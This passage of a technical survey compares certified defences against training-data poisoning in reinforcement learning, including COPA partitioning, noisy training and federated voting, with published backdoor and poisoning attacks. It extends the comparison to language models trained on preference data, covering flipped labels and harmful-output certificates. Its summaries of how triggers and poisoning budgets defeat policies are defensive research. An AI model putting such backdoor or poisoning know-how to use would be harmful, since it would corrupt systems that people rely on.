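The Breakout results are puzzling for a related reason: with DQN at the middle noise level, the mean threshold is 7.9 for altered transitions and 7.6 for altered trajectories. The trajectory threshold should be far lower, because in batches of 32, any one of the 3,648 trajectories would appear about 550 times as often as any one of the 2 million transitions. Shorter training on trajectories could explain the similarity only if it used about 1/300,000 as many updates.

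The real sampling rate for trajectories may have been much lower than the stated batch size implies, so the trajectory thresholds could be correct. This objection does not seem to apply to the transition thresholds, because by the same calculation the Freeway mean of 145.5 altered transitions would be possible even after hundreds of thousands of updates.

No published reply appears to have recomputed the thresholds for policies. Until somebody does, COPA's thresholds are the more dependable protection against forged trajectories, because anyone who has the votes can check them by counting. Noisy training still has the stronger case for attacks on individual transitions and for environments that COPA can't handle, but its reward bounds against forged trajectories, including the 7.17% figure, need the same recalculation as its action thresholds.

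### Later methods

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also improves the accounting. It tracks the smallest valid δ for every ε, rather than a single pair of ε and δ, and treats each mix of additions and removals separately. For image classifiers, this gives larger certificates than Rényi accounting.

Its settings allow a rough comparison with partitioning. The noisy classifiers train on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 for eight epochs, in batches of 128 and at a noise level of 3. If at least 99% of such classifiers would give an image the same label, the certificate covers about 48 additions or removals. DPA with 100 partitions can cover at most 50. But to establish that level of agreement with 99.9% confidence, the defender would need to train about 690 classifiers, all of which agree. Both kinds of classifier start from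 a network already trained on ImageNet, and the certificates assume that an attacker can't tamper with ImageNet.

The same framework can combine partitioning with noise on the test image. It treats DPA as choosing one of N partitions at random, so R changes to the training data affect the chosen partition with probability at most R/N. With noise added to the test image, the combined privacy parameter δ is R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ₀, where δ₀ is the value for the noise alone. The resulting certificate covers an attacker who poisons the training data and also alters the test image, which COPA's threat model excludes. Applying it to a policy would require many noisy copies of every state, and the published tests cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

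*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish a small vetted set from the rest of the data, then gives less weight to trajectories that look unlike the vetted ones. The method needs no prior knowledge of how the attacker poisoned the data, but the defender must have clean expert demonstrations to use as the vetted set.

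## Voting among policies trained by separate groups of agents

COPA and noisy training assume that the defender holds the recordings. In federated reinforcement learning, many agents gather experience and keep it private, and a central server builds a shared policy from the updates they send. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) applies partitioning and voting here by splitting up the agents instead of the data. Its method also works with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, which COPA's voting rules can't handle.

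### Why the agent becomes the unit

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the example of hospitals that each have too few patient records to train a good policy for clinical decisions, but whose records are too sensitive to share. A federated system avoids sharing them by training in rounds. The server sends its current policy to the agents. Each agent follows that policy in its own environment, uses the resulting trajectories to compute an update to the policy's weights, and sends back only that update. The server then combines the updates, most simply by averaging them (FedAvg). The agents collect new trajectories in every round, so this is not offline reinforcement learning.

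The server never sees the trajectories, so it can't partition them by hash. Counting poisoned trajectories would be little use anyway. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert* that one malicious participant can alter any number of its own examples, which breaks a certificate that limits the number of altered examples. In the Cart Pole tests by Fang and colleagues, each agent collects 5,000 trajectories, so corrupting one agent could amount to an attack of size 10,000 in COPA's count. A malicious agent can also skip training and send any update. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) found in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* that a few corrupted agents can degrade the policy for all agents.

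Most defences change how the server combines updates. The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. FedPG-BR, from Fan and colleagues, discards updates that lie far from the others and adds experience the server collects itself. They prove that if fewer than half of the agents are faulty, training converges to a policy that small changes to the weights would barely improve. That policy can still be poor, and the proof gives no guarantee about any particular action.

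### The vote and its conditions

Fang and colleagues assign each agent to one of K separate groups by hashing its ID. Each group trains its own policy in the usual rounds, with any combining rule. At each state the K policies vote on the action, and a tie goes to the lower-numbered action. The theorem is DPA's certificate with groups of agents in place of partitions. It guarantees that the chosen action stays the same as long as the number of malicious agents is at most half the vote margin after tie-breaking, rounded down.

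In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft can do nothing (action 0) or fire its left, main or right engine (actions 1 to 3). If five groups cast four votes for the main engine and one for doing nothing, and doing nothing would win a tie, the threshold is (4 − 1 − 1)/2 = 1. One malicious agent could at worst make the vote three to two, but two could reverse it. The threshold would be two for a unanimous vote and zero for a vote of three to two.

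A compromised agent keeps its ID and so stays in its group, which is why it counts as only one change, whereas a replaced trajectory counts as two in COPA. Cao and colleagues, who developed the same method for classifiers, explicitly state the condition that participants can't change their IDs after registering. They also fix the random seeds so that an unaffected group always trains the same model.

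In reinforcement learning, a policy also depends on chance events in the agents' environments, so fixing the seeds doesn't make training deterministic. The theorem can still be read as comparing what happened with what would have happened if the malicious agents had been honest and the other groups had had exactly the same experience. That requires the groups not to affect one another. Fan and colleagues assume that every agent acts in a separate copy of the environment, which would be true of simulators but not of cars on the same road. A malicious car could change what honest cars in every other group experience, which would invalidate the certificate. Each policy must also vote for its most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

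Voting among K groups can tolerate at most K/2 malicious agents, and K can't exceed the number of agents. With 1,000 participants in 500 groups, Cao and colleagues certified correct answers for 81% of MNIST test images against 100 malicious participants. Those groups had two members on average, which is enough to learn handwritten digits. With 30 agents, tolerating nine malicious ones would take at least 18 groups, most of them with only one or two members. The agents would then lose most of the benefit of learning together.

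Each agent helps train only its own group's policy, so it does no more work than it would in training a single shared policy. The theorem applies to one state at a time and does not bound total reward. For discrete actions, COPA's search could provide such a bound, since it needs only the votes and a deterministic simulator.

### Combining continuous actions

For continuous actions, Fang and colleagues replace the vote with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the K proposed actions. For a single number, such as an angle, this is the ordinary median. If n′ agents are malicious and n′ is less than K/2, the combined action moves by at most

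2w(K − n′) / (K − 2n′)

where w is the distance from the clean combined action to the farthest clean proposal.

Suppose the attack moves the combined action by a distance R. At least K − n′ proposals are unchanged. Each of these lies within w of the old combined action, so it lies at least R − w from the new one. Moving from the old action to the new one therefore adds at least R − 2w to the total distance for each unchanged proposal and subtracts at most R for each changed one. The new action has the smallest total distance, so (K − n′)(R − 2w) can't be more than n′R, which rearranges to the bound.

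If five policies propose angles of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 degrees, the combined action is 0 and w is 2. The bound is 5.3 degrees for one malicious agent and 12 degrees for two. A unanimous vote among five policies guarantees that two malicious agents cannot change the action. A car that steers 12 degrees away from its intended angle could leave the road, so the usefulness of the continuous guarantee depends on how much error the task can tolerate.

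When the action is a single number, the bound is far looser than necessary. With at most two malicious agents among the five groups, the median always lies between the lowest and highest unchanged proposals, so it can't move by more than w, which is 2 degrees here. The general formula matters for actions with several components, such as steering and braking together.

A single outlying policy can also inflate the bound. If the proposals are −1, 0, 0, 1 and 20 degrees, w is 20 and the bound for one malicious agent is 53 degrees. The argument requires only that enough unchanged proposals lie close to the combined action, so the defender can treat the outlier as if it were malicious too. Then w = 1 and n′ = 2, and the bound falls to 6 degrees.

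Neither kind of guarantee helps much where the policies disagree. Suppose three policies steer 10 degrees left around an obstacle and two steer 10 degrees right. The median is left, but one malicious agent can switch it to right, a 20-degree shift that the theorem allows. A vote between "left" and "right" would also have a threshold of zero in this case. The guarantees differ more where the policies nearly agree. A vote guarantees the same action up to its threshold and nothing beyond it, while the continuous bound loosens gradually until half of the groups may be corrupt.

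Small changes to the action at each step can add up to a very different episode, and Fang and colleagues don't bound the effect on reward. The noisy training of Liu and colleagues bounds total reward for continuous actions but not the actions themselves. The geometric-median argument depends only on how many of the K proposals change, so it would also work for COPA's subpolicies. An offline defender could use it to bound continuous actions without changing how the subpolicies are trained.

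### Tests with 30 agents

Fang and colleagues ran experiments on Lunar Lander and two tasks of balancing a pole on a moving cart: Cart Pole, with two actions and a maximum reward of 500, and Inverted Pendulum, with a continuous force and a maximum of 1,000. By default, they split 30 agents, nine of them malicious, into five groups. In Cart Pole, a single policy trained with FedPG-BR fell from 500 to 101.4 under their strongest attack, while the ensemble kept the full 500. In Inverted Pendulum, a single policy trained with the trimmed mean scored 152.7 under a different attack, while the ensemble scored 1,000. In Lunar Lander, a single policy trained with the median rule fell from 219.3 to −33.3, while the ensemble's reward stayed close to that of unattacked FedAvg.

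On clean data, the ensemble did about as well as a single policy trained with FedAvg. Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum are weak tests of this because both methods reach the maximum. The Lunar Lander results in *When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) are more informative. Averaged over four combining rules with three runs each, clean policies earned about 217 with five groups and 221 with one. Single runs ranged from 163 to 258, so the four-point difference is probably noise.

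The theorem can't explain the ensemble's success under attack. With five groups, it covers at most two malicious agents, and these tests had nine. The ensemble also withstood attacks in Cart Pole with 12 malicious agents out of 30, and with 27 out of 90 in nine groups, where the theorem covers at most four. If nine malicious agents are randomly assigned to five groups of six, the chance that three groups have none is about 1 in 6,500. So most of the policies had probably learned from at least one malicious agent, and the combining rules inside the groups must have prevented much of the damage. With plain averaging inside the groups, the ensemble remained vulnerable.

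Yet the same combining rules had failed when a single policy was trained with the same share of malicious agents. The malicious agents may have been spread unevenly, leaving enough groups with only a few for those groups' policies to win the vote. Fang and colleagues don't report how many malicious agents each group had.

Zheng and Chen used ten malicious agents, two in each group of six, and a newer attack. The table shows the average loss of reward over three runs. Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part arm above a line, has rewards between −500 and 0.

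| Combining rule | Lunar Lander, one policy | Lunar Lander, five groups | Acrobot, one policy | Acrobot, five groups | Cart Pole, one policy | Cart Pole, five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −57.2 | 79.9 | 351.2 | 120.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| FedPG-BR | 288.0 | 218.8 | 70.6 | 194.8 | 114.3 | 110.6 |
| Median | 434.4 | 175.8 | 284.9 | 151.2 | 42.8 | 8.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 193.4 | 174.0 | 313.0 | 324.0 | 5.9 | 66.4 |

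The ensemble lost less reward than the single policy in only seven of the 12 comparisons. With FedPG-BR in Lunar Lander, the ensemble's average reward fell from about 229 to 10. These results don't contradict the theorem, because all five groups contained malicious agents. But they mean a defender can't count on the resistance that Fang and colleagues measured when 30% of agents were malicious.

Even the certified protection may be weak with so few groups. In clean Lunar Lander episodes that Zheng and Chen logged, the top two actions tied at 7.9% of steps, where the theorem guarantees no protection against even one malicious agent. In the attacked run, they tied at 38% of steps. Fang and colleagues report rewards but no thresholds, so it isn't clear how often their policies would have tolerated even one malicious agent.

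### A newer certificate, for policies that write text

No other partition-based certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover policies for games, driving or robots. The closest one, from *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, covers language models. A model that writes one token at a time can be seen as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Some of the models tested in the paper learned from recorded human preferences between pairs of answers, which is fairly close to offline reinforcement learning.

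The paper distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that the output doesn't change, and validity means that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. For a single vote, COPA's formula for the possible actions at a state already covers validity. In the earlier example with votes of 10, nine and one, the stability threshold is zero, but forcing the third-placed action takes seven changes. Validity is useful when many actions are harmless and only a few are dangerous, as in driving.

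As with the actions in an episode, the certificate for a whole passage is the lowest threshold among its tokens. For validity, the method computes how many changes would force the next token after each partial version of the harmful phrase. It again takes the lowest threshold, which is more cautious than necessary. The attacker has to force every token, so the highest threshold would also be a valid limit.

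The table shows results for OLMo-1B with 20 partitions of preference data and an ordinary majority vote. The lengths are averages over the test prompts.

| Guarantee | Size 1 | Size 5 | Size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token can't change | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| Tokens certified not to change | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| First token can't become the harmful one | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Tokens before the harmful text could continue | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

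Even against a single change, the output stays stable for only about six tokens, which suggests that certifying every action in a 2,000-step game would be difficult. Run-Off Election raised the share of stable first tokens at size 9 from 45.5% to 62.0%, but the average stable length at that size was still below one token.

Thresholds were much higher for tool choice. The median validity threshold, which counts any other valid tool call as harmful, was 249 out of a possible 250 for the ensemble of 500 models. A threshold that high requires almost unanimous agreement among the models. In the median case, an attacker would have to change about 0.5% of the training examples to force a different call.

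The models can also vote on five-token phrases, which cuts the computation for validity to about a fifth and gave similar guarantees in the tests. For a game-playing policy, this would mean voting on short sequences of actions. That could work in a deterministic game, but in one with randomness the policies would have to commit to several actions before seeing the result of the first.

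## Attack experiments set against certified thresholds

Published attacks on offline reinforcement learning typically alter 1% to 10% of the training data, and policies trained on the altered data often lose most of their reward. With 50 partitions, COPA can't certify anything beyond 25 added or removed trajectories, which is 0.02% of its Freeway dataset. Nearly all of these experiments use undefended policies and attacks far larger than any COPA certificate covers.

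### Losses of reward in undefended policies

Most of the experiments use public recordings of three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Half Cheetah. They mostly attack algorithms such as CQL, BCQ, BEAR and IQL, which steer a policy away from actions the recordings don't support.

Several of the attacks plant a backdoor, so that the policy behaves normally until the attacker presents a trigger (a particular pattern in the state) and then acts badly. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest such result for offline reinforcement learning, with 10% of the transitions altered and policies trained with nine algorithms. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, the average reward fell by 63.2% in Hopper, 53.9% in Half Cheetah, 64.7% in Walker2d and 47.4% in the driving simulator Carla. Without the trigger, it fell by 3.4%. Further training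 on clean data barely weakened the backdoor. Two methods for detecting poisoned examples had average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect. To know whether a certificate covers an attack, a defender needs an upper limit on the attack's size, and detectors this weak can't provide one.

In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) altered 5% of the transitions. In Walker2d, showing the trigger every tenth step cut CQL's reward from 3,430 to 452, IQL's from 1,429 to 141 and BCQ's from 2,035 to 372. The effect depends heavily on how often the attacker can show the trigger. When it appeared every twentieth step, CQL still earned 3,166. In Half Cheetah, five consecutive triggered steps reduced CQL's reward by less than 2%.

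Other attacks need no trigger. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhou, Man and colleagues, reports an average performance loss of 83% from small changes to 1% of the transitions. The loss rose to 90% when the attacker knew more about what a trained network extracts from the data. The experiments used only one random seed per simulator, so luck in training may account for part of the loss.

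Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) averaged their results over five seeds in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their largest losses in Walker2d were 82% for CQL, 83% for BCQ and 85% for BEAR, but only 33% for IQL. They list each budget as a pair of numbers, apparently the share of the data altered and the size of each change. If so, altering 10% of the data by 0.05 caused a 28% loss for CQL, while Zhou and colleagues report an 86% loss from altering a tenth as much data by up to 5%. The two scales may differ, but the gap is wide enough to justify a replication.

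An attacker may not need the rewards. In *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only recorded actions and cut scores by 73% to 80% in six tests, though they don't state what share of the data they altered. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, which contain no rewards.

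Of these experiments, only the one in *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports its budget in whole trajectories. It replaced up to 10% of the episodes in five of its six settings and 15% in the sixth. The backdoor stays weak until the data provider deletes some of the attacker's contributions on request. After the deletion, presenting the trigger on ten steps cut the reward by 25% to 45%.

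### The budgets in trajectories

A robot episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the usual Walker2d dataset of a million transitions holds about 1,000 full-length episodes. Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the transitions at random, which changes about 100 steps in each full-length episode. The chance that such an episode has no altered steps is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶. COPA counts whole episodes, so by its count the attack replaced the entire dataset.

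The table converts the Walker2d attacks into numbers of trajectories. "At least" marks a minimum, which assumes the attacker packed every change into as few full-length episodes as possible.

| Attack | Share altered | Algorithms | Loss of reward | Trajectories altered | COPA's poisoning size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, backdoor | 10% of transitions | Nine | 65% on average | All, about 1,000 | About 2,000 |
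| Zhao and colleagues, backdoor | 5% of transitions | CQL, IQL, BCQ | 82–90% | At least 50 | At least 100 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, backdoor | Up to 10% of trajectories | TD3+BC, BCQ, IQL | 25–33% | Up to about 100 | Up to about 200 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1% of transitions | CQL, BEAR, BCQ, imitation | 84–91% | At least 10 | At least 20 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Unclear | CQL, BCQ, BEAR, IQL | Up to 33–85% | Unclear | Unclear |
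| He and colleagues | Not stated | IQL, Decision Transformer | 74–77% | Unknown | Unknown |

The three backdoor attacks far exceed COPA's ceiling of 25 poisoned trajectories. To raise the ceiling to 200, a defender with 1,000 trajectories would need 400 partitions of two or three trajectories each. The attack on 1% of the transitions could in principle stay within the ceiling of 25, but probably doesn't. Zhou and colleagues altered sequences of five steps, and about 2,000 such sequences scattered at random would reach roughly 860 of the 1,000 trajectories.

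One of their tests used an attack closer to the size COPA can certify against. They limited the attacker to a consecutive stretch of 1% of the Walker2d data, and CQL still lost 70% of its reward. That stretch is ten thousand steps, which overlap ten or eleven full-length episodes. Replacing eleven episodes is an attack of size 22, and COPA could certify an action against it if at least 47 of 50 subpolicies agreed on that action. The average threshold in Freeway was about 17, and about 10 when the dataset was as small as this one, so most actions would go uncertified.

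Even this conversion is doubtful, because Zhou and colleagues also report a poisoning rate of 5% for the same attacker, and an attacker limited to 1% of a dataset can't alter 5% of it. The 5% may be a share of the accessible data. In that case, altering 500 transitions out of a million reduced the policy's reward by 70%, which would be a surprisingly large effect. Or the attacker may have studied 1% of the data and altered transitions elsewhere, in which case the count of eleven episodes would not apply.

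COPA's thresholds cover twice as many altered trajectories when an attack does not change the states, because the hash then assigns each trajectory to the same partition as before. This doubled coverage would apply to the attack by He and colleagues in a task with a finite set of actions, but without knowing its budget, we cannot tell whether the attack falls within a threshold.

Noisy training covers larger attacks, if its guarantees are correct. In Half Cheetah, Liu and colleagues could still certify some reward with 400 of 2,000 trajectories poisoned. According to them, the method tolerates about ten times as many altered transitions as poisoned trajectories, which suggests a limit of about 4,000 transitions, or 0.2% of the data. Attacks on 1% and 10% of the transitions would be five and fifty times this limit. An attack on 10% of trajectories would fall within the trajectory guarantee,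 but a backdoor raises a further problem.

### The state that contains the trigger

COPA assumes that nobody tampers with the trained policy's observations, but a backdoor attacker does. The proof for single actions still holds, because it uses the votes at a given state and doesn't depend on how that state arose. A state with a trigger added is a different state, with its own votes and threshold.

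A high threshold at an ordinary state gives no protection against a backdoor. Suppose that at an ordinary Freeway state, 45 of 50 subpolicies vote to move up and five to do nothing, with ties going to "do nothing". The threshold is 19. Then a small white square appears in a corner of the screen. No subpolicy was trained on such a square, so their outputs vary, and the vote is 28 to 22 for moving up, which gives a threshold of 2. An attack of size 3 could make the chicken stand still whenever the square appears, even though the action at the ordinary state is certified up to size 19.

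The defender doesn't know the trigger in advance and can't test every possible pattern. But a threshold computed while the policy runs uses the votes at the observed state, including any trigger. If the threshold is at least as large as the attack, the policy takes the same action in that state as it would have if trained on clean data. That action may still differ from the one it would take without the trigger, because a strange mark on the screen can also mislead a network trained on clean data.

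An attacker who alters every trajectory, as Gong and colleagues did, could plant the backdoor in all 50 subpolicies, which would make the certified threshold high but useless.

Pooling votes over time should weaken short triggers. It makes TPARL slow to change its action, so a one-step trigger would not change the action even if the backdoor worked in every subpolicy. A trigger that lasts ten steps would still work. Nobody has measured this effect, because the backdoor tests all used robots or cars with continuous actions, where TPARL can't run.

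Reward bounds don't carry over in the same way. COPA searches only the states that the game itself can produce, so it doesn't cover states where an attacker has added a white square. The bound from noisy training likewise applies to the average reward in episodes without triggers. For a fixed and known schedule of triggers, the same inequality would hold with both rewards measured in triggered episodes, but the defender would have to know the trigger to estimate the clean policy's reward in those episodes.

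Neither method covers an attacker who tampers with the model itself. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes a backdoor that an attacker adds to a policy after training, so limits on changes to the training data do not apply.

### When deleting data strengthens a backdoor

The attack by Wang, Li and colleagues shows why removals have to count towards the poisoning size. In their Hopper test with TD3+BC, the trigger cut the reward by 5% before they deleted trajectories and by 26% afterwards. When they instead deleted the same number of clean trajectories as a control, the trigger's effect grew much less.

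The attacker controlled 10% of the episodes in that test, and three-quarters of those were later deleted. The Hopper dataset has 2 million transitions, or about 2,000 full-length episodes. If an outside contributor had added the poisoned episodes, the poisoning size would have been about 200 before the deletion and about 50 after it. The deletion made the backdoor stronger even though it brought the dataset closer to the clean one, so a smaller poisoning size does not always mean less damage.

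A provider could use a certificate to check a deletion request in advance. If the threshold at some state is at least 150, removing any 150 trajectories leaves the action there unchanged. A threshold that high would take at least 300 partitions, each with about seven episodes. The provider would also need the threshold at states that contain the trigger, and an ordinary test run won't visit those states.

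### A certified defence under attack

The only direct test of a certified defence for offline reinforcement learning appears to be Liu and colleagues' test of noisy training. They trained Half Cheetah policies at the middle noise level, where the average reward on clean data was 87.0. One attack replaced the recorded rewards in some trajectories with random numbers, and the other reversed their sign. The table compares the results of 150 runs per attack with the certified lower limit on the average reward.

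| Attack | Trajectories poisoned | Average reward | Lowest single run | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 200 of 2,000 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 400 of 2,000 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
| Reversed rewards | 200 of 2,000 | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Reversed rewards | 400 of 2,000 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

The worst attack reduced the reward by 30%, while the certificate allows a loss of up to 73%. This gap is little evidence of how conservative the certificate is, because the certificate covers any change to the poisoned trajectories, while these two attacks altered only rewards and were not designed to find the most damaging changes.

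The test also can't settle the doubts about how poisoned trajectories are counted in noisy training. An average below the limit would have revealed an error, but weak attacks would likely produce an average above it whether or not the limit is correct.

The results also don't show how much the noise helped, because Liu and colleagues don't report the same attacks on a policy trained without it. Their Half Cheetah policies used IQL, which lost far less than the other three algorithms in the Walker2d tests by Qiu and colleagues, so some of the resistance may come from IQL itself.

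### Partitioned policies beyond their thresholds

No published experiment appears to have attacked a partitioned offline policy, within or beyond its certified thresholds. Wu and colleagues computed certificates for COPA, and Liu and colleagues recomputed its thresholds, but neither group ran poisoning attacks. The nearest evidence comes from federated learning, where ensembles kept their reward in some tests and lost much of it in others when they faced more malicious agents than their theorem covers.

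Simple arithmetic suggests that partitioning could help somewhat beyond its certified thresholds. In Hopper, 50 backdoor episodes remain after the deletion. If a similar attack were made on a task with a finite list of actions, and the hash scattered those 50 episodes at random over 50 partitions, about 32 partitions would receive at least one, and the backdoor could win the vote. With 100 partitions, only about 40 would receive one. The other 60 or so subpolicies would be trained without poison, and if they agreed, they would outvote the rest. The certificate would cover this attack only if the clean vote were unanimous, because it has to allow for an attacker who places each episode in a different partition.

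How often a single poisoned episode takes over a subpolicy is unknown. An experiment could measure this by poisoning a growing number of partitions in Freeway and recording when the action changes. If most subpolicies withstood one forged game among 2,400, the actual tolerance would be well above the certified one.

### Flipped preference labels

Developers also train language models on recorded human preferences. Each record contains two answers to a prompt and a label marking the one a person preferred. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can flip labels but can't add or remove records. It analyses simple models that learn only weights on fixed features and are trained with direct preference optimization, which uses the comparisons without first learning a reward function.

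In one test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Yang and colleagues first picked seven labels to flip and made the resulting policy the attacker's target. The attack then flipped seven labels, and the retrained policy ended up about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. This shows that a search can recover a known attack, but not that seven flips can produce any policy an attacker might choose.

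They also prove when no attack with K flips can succeed. In these models, each flip shifts the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, by a fixed vector. Let B be the length of the longest such vector and μ the greatest similarity in direction between any two, from 0 to 1. If the attacker needs a total shift of length G and can accept an error of ε, then K flips are too few whenever

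(G − ε)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 1, μ = 0.2 and K = 10, the right-hand side is 28, so ten flips can't produce a shift longer than about 5.3. This certificate rules out one chosen target policy, while COPA's rules out any change to a given action. Unlike COPA's, this certificate needs no partitions, but it doesn't apply to a full language model, where the effect of a flip changes as the weights change.

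*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* gives a partition-based certificate for models trained on preference data. With 20 models, it covers at most ten changes, or five flipped labels. No published certificate appears to treat flipped preferences separately, as Levine and Feizi do for changed image labels. Assigning examples to partitions with a hash that ignores the label would raise the limit for the same ensemble to ten flips.
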